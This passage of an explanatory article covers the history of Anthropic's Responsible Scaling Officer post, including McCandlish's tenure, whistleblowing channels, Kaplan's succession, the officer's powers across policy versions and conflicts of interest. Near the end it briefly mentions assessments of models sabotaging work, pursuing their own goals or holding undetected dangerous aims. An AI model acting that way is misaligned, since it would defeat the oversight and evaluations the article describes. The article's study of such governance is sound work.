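It is harder to say whether he meant to mislead anyone. Nanda thought it quite possible that McCandlish hadn't known of the explicit agreements. Another reader guessed he was honestly confused, and a third thought "unclear" was normal language for a spokesperson, not a lie. McCandlish was also stating a company position, so others at Anthropic may well have helped word it.

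A long critique of Anthropic's leadership revived the accusation in November 2025, citing Nanda's account. It added, without naming a source, that Anthropic had refused at least one employee's request to drop the clause. It also argued that the company corrected course only after the practice became public. That conflicts with McCandlish's statement that the work began on 1 June, although outsiders have only the company's word for that date. One reader agreed that the critique had gathered real evidence of shady conduct, but said that as a whole it aimed to lower trust in Anthropic and made it hard to tell what its author knew from what the author had inferred. Another defended it as grounded in fact. The complaint about inference applies less to the accusation about the clauses, because Nanda had published their text.

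### The reporting line and the officer's name

Near the end of the first comment, McCandlish mentioned the anonymous line for reporting non-compliance with the RSP, which Anthropic had announced in May. He wrote that any employee could use it to raise "issues like this" without fear of retaliation. He did not mention that the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or that he was the officer. An employee who followed his suggestion would have been complaining about the company's contracts to the person who had just defended the company over them. A report also would not have met Habryka's objection, which was about what former staff could tell the public, because it would have stayed inside the company.

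McCandlish was probably not trying to hide the connection, since a colleague stated it in the same thread when someone asked who handled the complaints. The colleague, an Anthropic employee, said an internal link led to a two-page policy and then to a reporting platform run by another company. People could also use the platform from a personal device and after leaving Anthropic. Anyone who filed a report received a random password and could log in later to add documents or exchange messages. The employee admitted that when only one person could have known the facts in a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

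By default the report went to the officer, "currently Sam McCandlish". Staff who did not trust the officer could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. This meant they could bypass the officer even before Anthropic wrote a way to do so into version 2.0 of the policy that October. A commenter wanted staff to be able to take complaints about the chief executive to a board member other than Daniela or Dario Amodei, who are siblings. The employee agreed to suggest it.

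That comment, from July 2024 or soon after, is the earliest public naming of McCandlish as officer with a reasonably firm date, though it may not have been the first. Wikipedia's *Draft:Sam McCandlish*, which is still awaiting review, cites a 2024 Business Insider article that called McCandlish both chief technology officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, but the draft doesn't give the month. Unless that article came out early in the year, Anthropic's policy had been in force for about nine months before the public could learn who was responsible for carrying it out, and the name came from an employee answering a question on a forum.

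## The handover to Jared Kaplan and the later course of the office

Anthropic announced McCandlish's replacement on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 of the policy took effect. In its post on the new policy, Anthropic wrote that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, would succeed McCandlish, "who held this role over the last year". It credited McCandlish with overseeing the policy's first implementation and said he would continue to focus on his duties as chief technology officer. "Over the last year" could mean that he started in September 2023, when version 1.0 took effect, or a month or two later.

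Anthropic did not give a reason for the change. Workload is the easiest reason to infer, since the company mentioned McCandlish's other job when announcing the change and was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams involved. But Kaplan was a busy executive too, so replacing McCandlish with him would not have freed up much time by itself, though the new hire could.

Anthropic reported the shortfalls from the first compliance review in the same post, which suggests that it may have been unhappy with the first year. But nothing in the post connects the review with the change of officer, and McCandlish kept one of the most senior technical jobs in the company. Anthropic may also have wanted a new officer for a role that was about to become much bigger.

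By May 2024, a job board had listed Anthropic's advertisement for a risk manager, who would run "fire drills" to expose weak points in the RSP's procedures and help the officer brief the company's executives. By October, Anthropic had an RSP team for drafting, assurance and execution across the company. The Head of Responsible Scaling would take on more of the coordination, leaving the decisions to the officer.

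### The officer's powers under version 2.0

In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic listed seven duties for the officer. The officer would propose changes to it, approve relevant training and deployment decisions, review major contracts, oversee implementation (including whether it had enough resources), handle reports of non-compliance, tell the board promptly about serious breaches, and make judgement calls on what the policy meant.

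The most important decision was whether a model was far enough from a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it would need stronger safeguards. The officer could order a full assessment at any time, even if none was due. Staff then had to map the likely threats, test a version of the model without its safety training, try to draw out any dangerous ability a realistic attacker could, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round. They put their case in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the officer made the "ultimate determination".

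If the people who wanted to go ahead could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. The procedure had no tie-break for the two decision-makers. The natural reading is that both had to agree, in which case an officer who remained unconvinced could force the company to adopt stronger safeguards. McCandlish had no formal power like this. Still, the other decision-maker was the officer's own chief executive, and a policy cannot guarantee that an officer will be willing to hold out against the boss.

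The officer could also slow training without the chief executive. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit the next increase in effective compute to less than the usual fourfold until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Suppose the threshold is at effective compute T and staff estimate the model is at 0.8T. The usual allowance would let training continue to 3.2T before the next check, while a limit of 1.2 times would stop it at 0.96T. Like the old safety buffer, this works only with a decent estimate of T.

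Anthropic had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the LTBT before acting on it, but did not need their approval. The table compares McCandlish's office with the one Kaplan took over and the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | No vote | Approves relevant decisions; judges with the chief executive whether a model is far enough from a threshold | Approves relevant decisions; gives final approval to Risk Reports with the chief executive |
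| Changes to the policy | No stated role | Proposes them to the board | Proposes them with the chief executive |
| Staff reports of non-compliance | System required only as part of reaching ASL-3 | Officer receives them | Staff have a choice of recipients, including the officer |
| What the board hears | Officer's quarterly report, including any deficiencies | Prompt notice of serious breaches; regular updates on substantial cases and trends | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of substantiated ones that involve a material safety risk |

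McCandlish had to report deficiencies to both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The non-compliance clauses in later versions of the policy mention only the board, although the trustees still receive the main decisions about risk.

Anthropic also wrote into version 2.0 the promises about non-disparagement agreements that McCandlish had made on LessWrong that summer, at least for future agreements.

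### Complaints about the officer

In version 2.0, Anthropic promised a way to report the officer's own conduct to the board, much like the one an employee had described on LessWrong that summer.

That route only helps when staff know their complaint is about the officer. Suppose an engineer thinks Anthropic has skipped a required test, but the officer has already decided that the wording does not require it. The engineer might see this as an ordinary breach and report it to the officer, who would then be reviewing his own decision. Version 2.0 also had the officer update the board on "substantial" cases, so an officer with an interest in a case had some say over whether it counted as substantial.

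Anthropic fixed much of this in 2026. According to the company's updates page, it issued a new reporting policy to staff in February and published it in March, with more channels and a way to make informal inquiries. Under version 3.4, the possible recipients include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. That condition would hardly be necessary if the officer were a compliance specialist who managed no one. The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including unsubstantiated ones, which leaves less room for reports to be filtered out before they reach it.

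### Were the officers independent?

McCandlish and Kaplan were both co-founders and senior technical executives while they held the post. A December 2025 study of AI companies' safety frameworks gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, but found it unclear whether the role was independent of the people who take the risks. Banks usually try to ensure that independence by not having the chief risk officer run a business line.

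Anthropic had good reasons to choose a co-founder for the post. The officer may have to tell the chief executive that an expensive training run should wait, and a co-founder is harder to ignore or dismiss than a compliance manager. The work also requires judging whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the testers did a poor job, and the people who train models are often the best at telling the difference. The first year only partly supports this argument, because some tests went ahead without standard prompting techniques while an expert in training language models held the post.

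The case against is that the officer was judging work that he or his close colleagues led. McCandlish had described to VentureBeat the temptation to make tests too easy, and that temptation is presumably stronger for an executive who wants the next model to succeed. Even without bad faith, someone who has spent months on a training run may find the reassuring explanation of an odd test result more convincing.

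The officers also had a lot of money at stake. Each of the seven co-founders was worth about $20 billion at the $83 share price of Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. A day earlier, Bilanz had put the figure at about $18 billion after each founder's planned sale of $250 million in shares. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5 per cent, each founder would lose roughly $1 billion on paper. The company was worth far less when McCandlish was officer, but he too had a financial incentive to avoid delays. The founders' stake also gives them a reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would destroy the same wealth, but the loss from a delay is immediate and nearly certain, while the catastrophe may never happen.

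Under version 3.4, Anthropic guards against this kind of conflict by requiring that external reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The section defining the officer's duties contains no such condition. An employee can hardly be as detached as an outside reviewer, but Anthropic could have chosen an officer who had no part in building the models and let the founders advise.

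The conflict differed for each officer. McCandlish had no formal vote, so it mattered most when he reported to the board on shortcomings in work close to his own. Kaplan had to approve decisions as well as report on them. A co-founder's technical knowledge is a good reason to include them in the discussion, but a weaker reason to make them the officer.

### The office under Kaplan and after version 3.0

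The biggest known test of the new powers came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company did not have to prove that the model was dangerous before taking that step. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the first policy's procedural commitments, including the appointment of an officer, carried over into versions 2.0 to 2.2. Under those rules, the decision to apply the safeguards belonged to Kaplan and Dario Amodei.

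In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, since stopping a skilled and trusted employee is extremely hard. The company did not say who proposed the change, but proposing changes was one of the officer's duties. The officer could therefore help to lower the standard and then judge, with the chief executive, whether Anthropic had met it. The main check on this was that the board had to approve policy changes.

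The judgements also became harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case about the dangers of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. But the company admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". An officer who has to weigh such assessments has much more room for bias than one who compares a score with a fixed limit.

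Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole framework with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Earlier versions had committed the company to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, so the officer no longer has a simple rule to enforce. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the most careless ones may set the pace.

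The chief executive and the officer now approve Risk Reports instead of the old reports. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, and each must explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the remaining risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models are very unlikely to have dangerous aims that show up across many situations and that testers have missed. McCandlish had to make sure that staff ran tests on time under version 1.0, while his successors have to decide whether they believe arguments like this one.

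Version 3.4 adds some outside checks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. The trustees can also request an external review and must approve the reviewers, powers they gained in April 2026. The first review under McCandlish was internal, but an outside party must now check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were sound.

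The description of the officer's role has narrowed slightly. Version 2.0 made the officer responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy, while version 3.4 limits the responsibility to implementing the policy. The company, rather than the officer, must now promptly notify the board of serious breaches, so the list of the officer's duties has shrunk from seven to six.

Anthropic does not name the officer in version 3.4, and its updates page, which has entries up to May 2026, reports no second handover. Kaplan may well still hold the post, but neither document confirms it.

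### McCandlish after the handover

McCandlish remained chief technology officer for about another year. In October 2025 Anthropic hired Rahul Patil from the payments company Stripe to replace him and made McCandlish chief architect. Patil took over engineering for products, computing infrastructure and security. McCandlish would concentrate on large-scale training, "continuing to lead pretraining" and taking charge of research productivity and reinforcement learning infrastructure.

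"Continuing" shows that McCandlish already led pretraining before the move, but not for how long. If he led it in 2023 and 2024, he was responsible both for the training runs and for making sure that staff stopped to test the resulting models. That would be the clearest example of the conflict of interest. As chief architect, he was one of the people whose work the officer has to approve.

He also kept a share of the control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Those votes do not cover the directors whom the LTBT elects.
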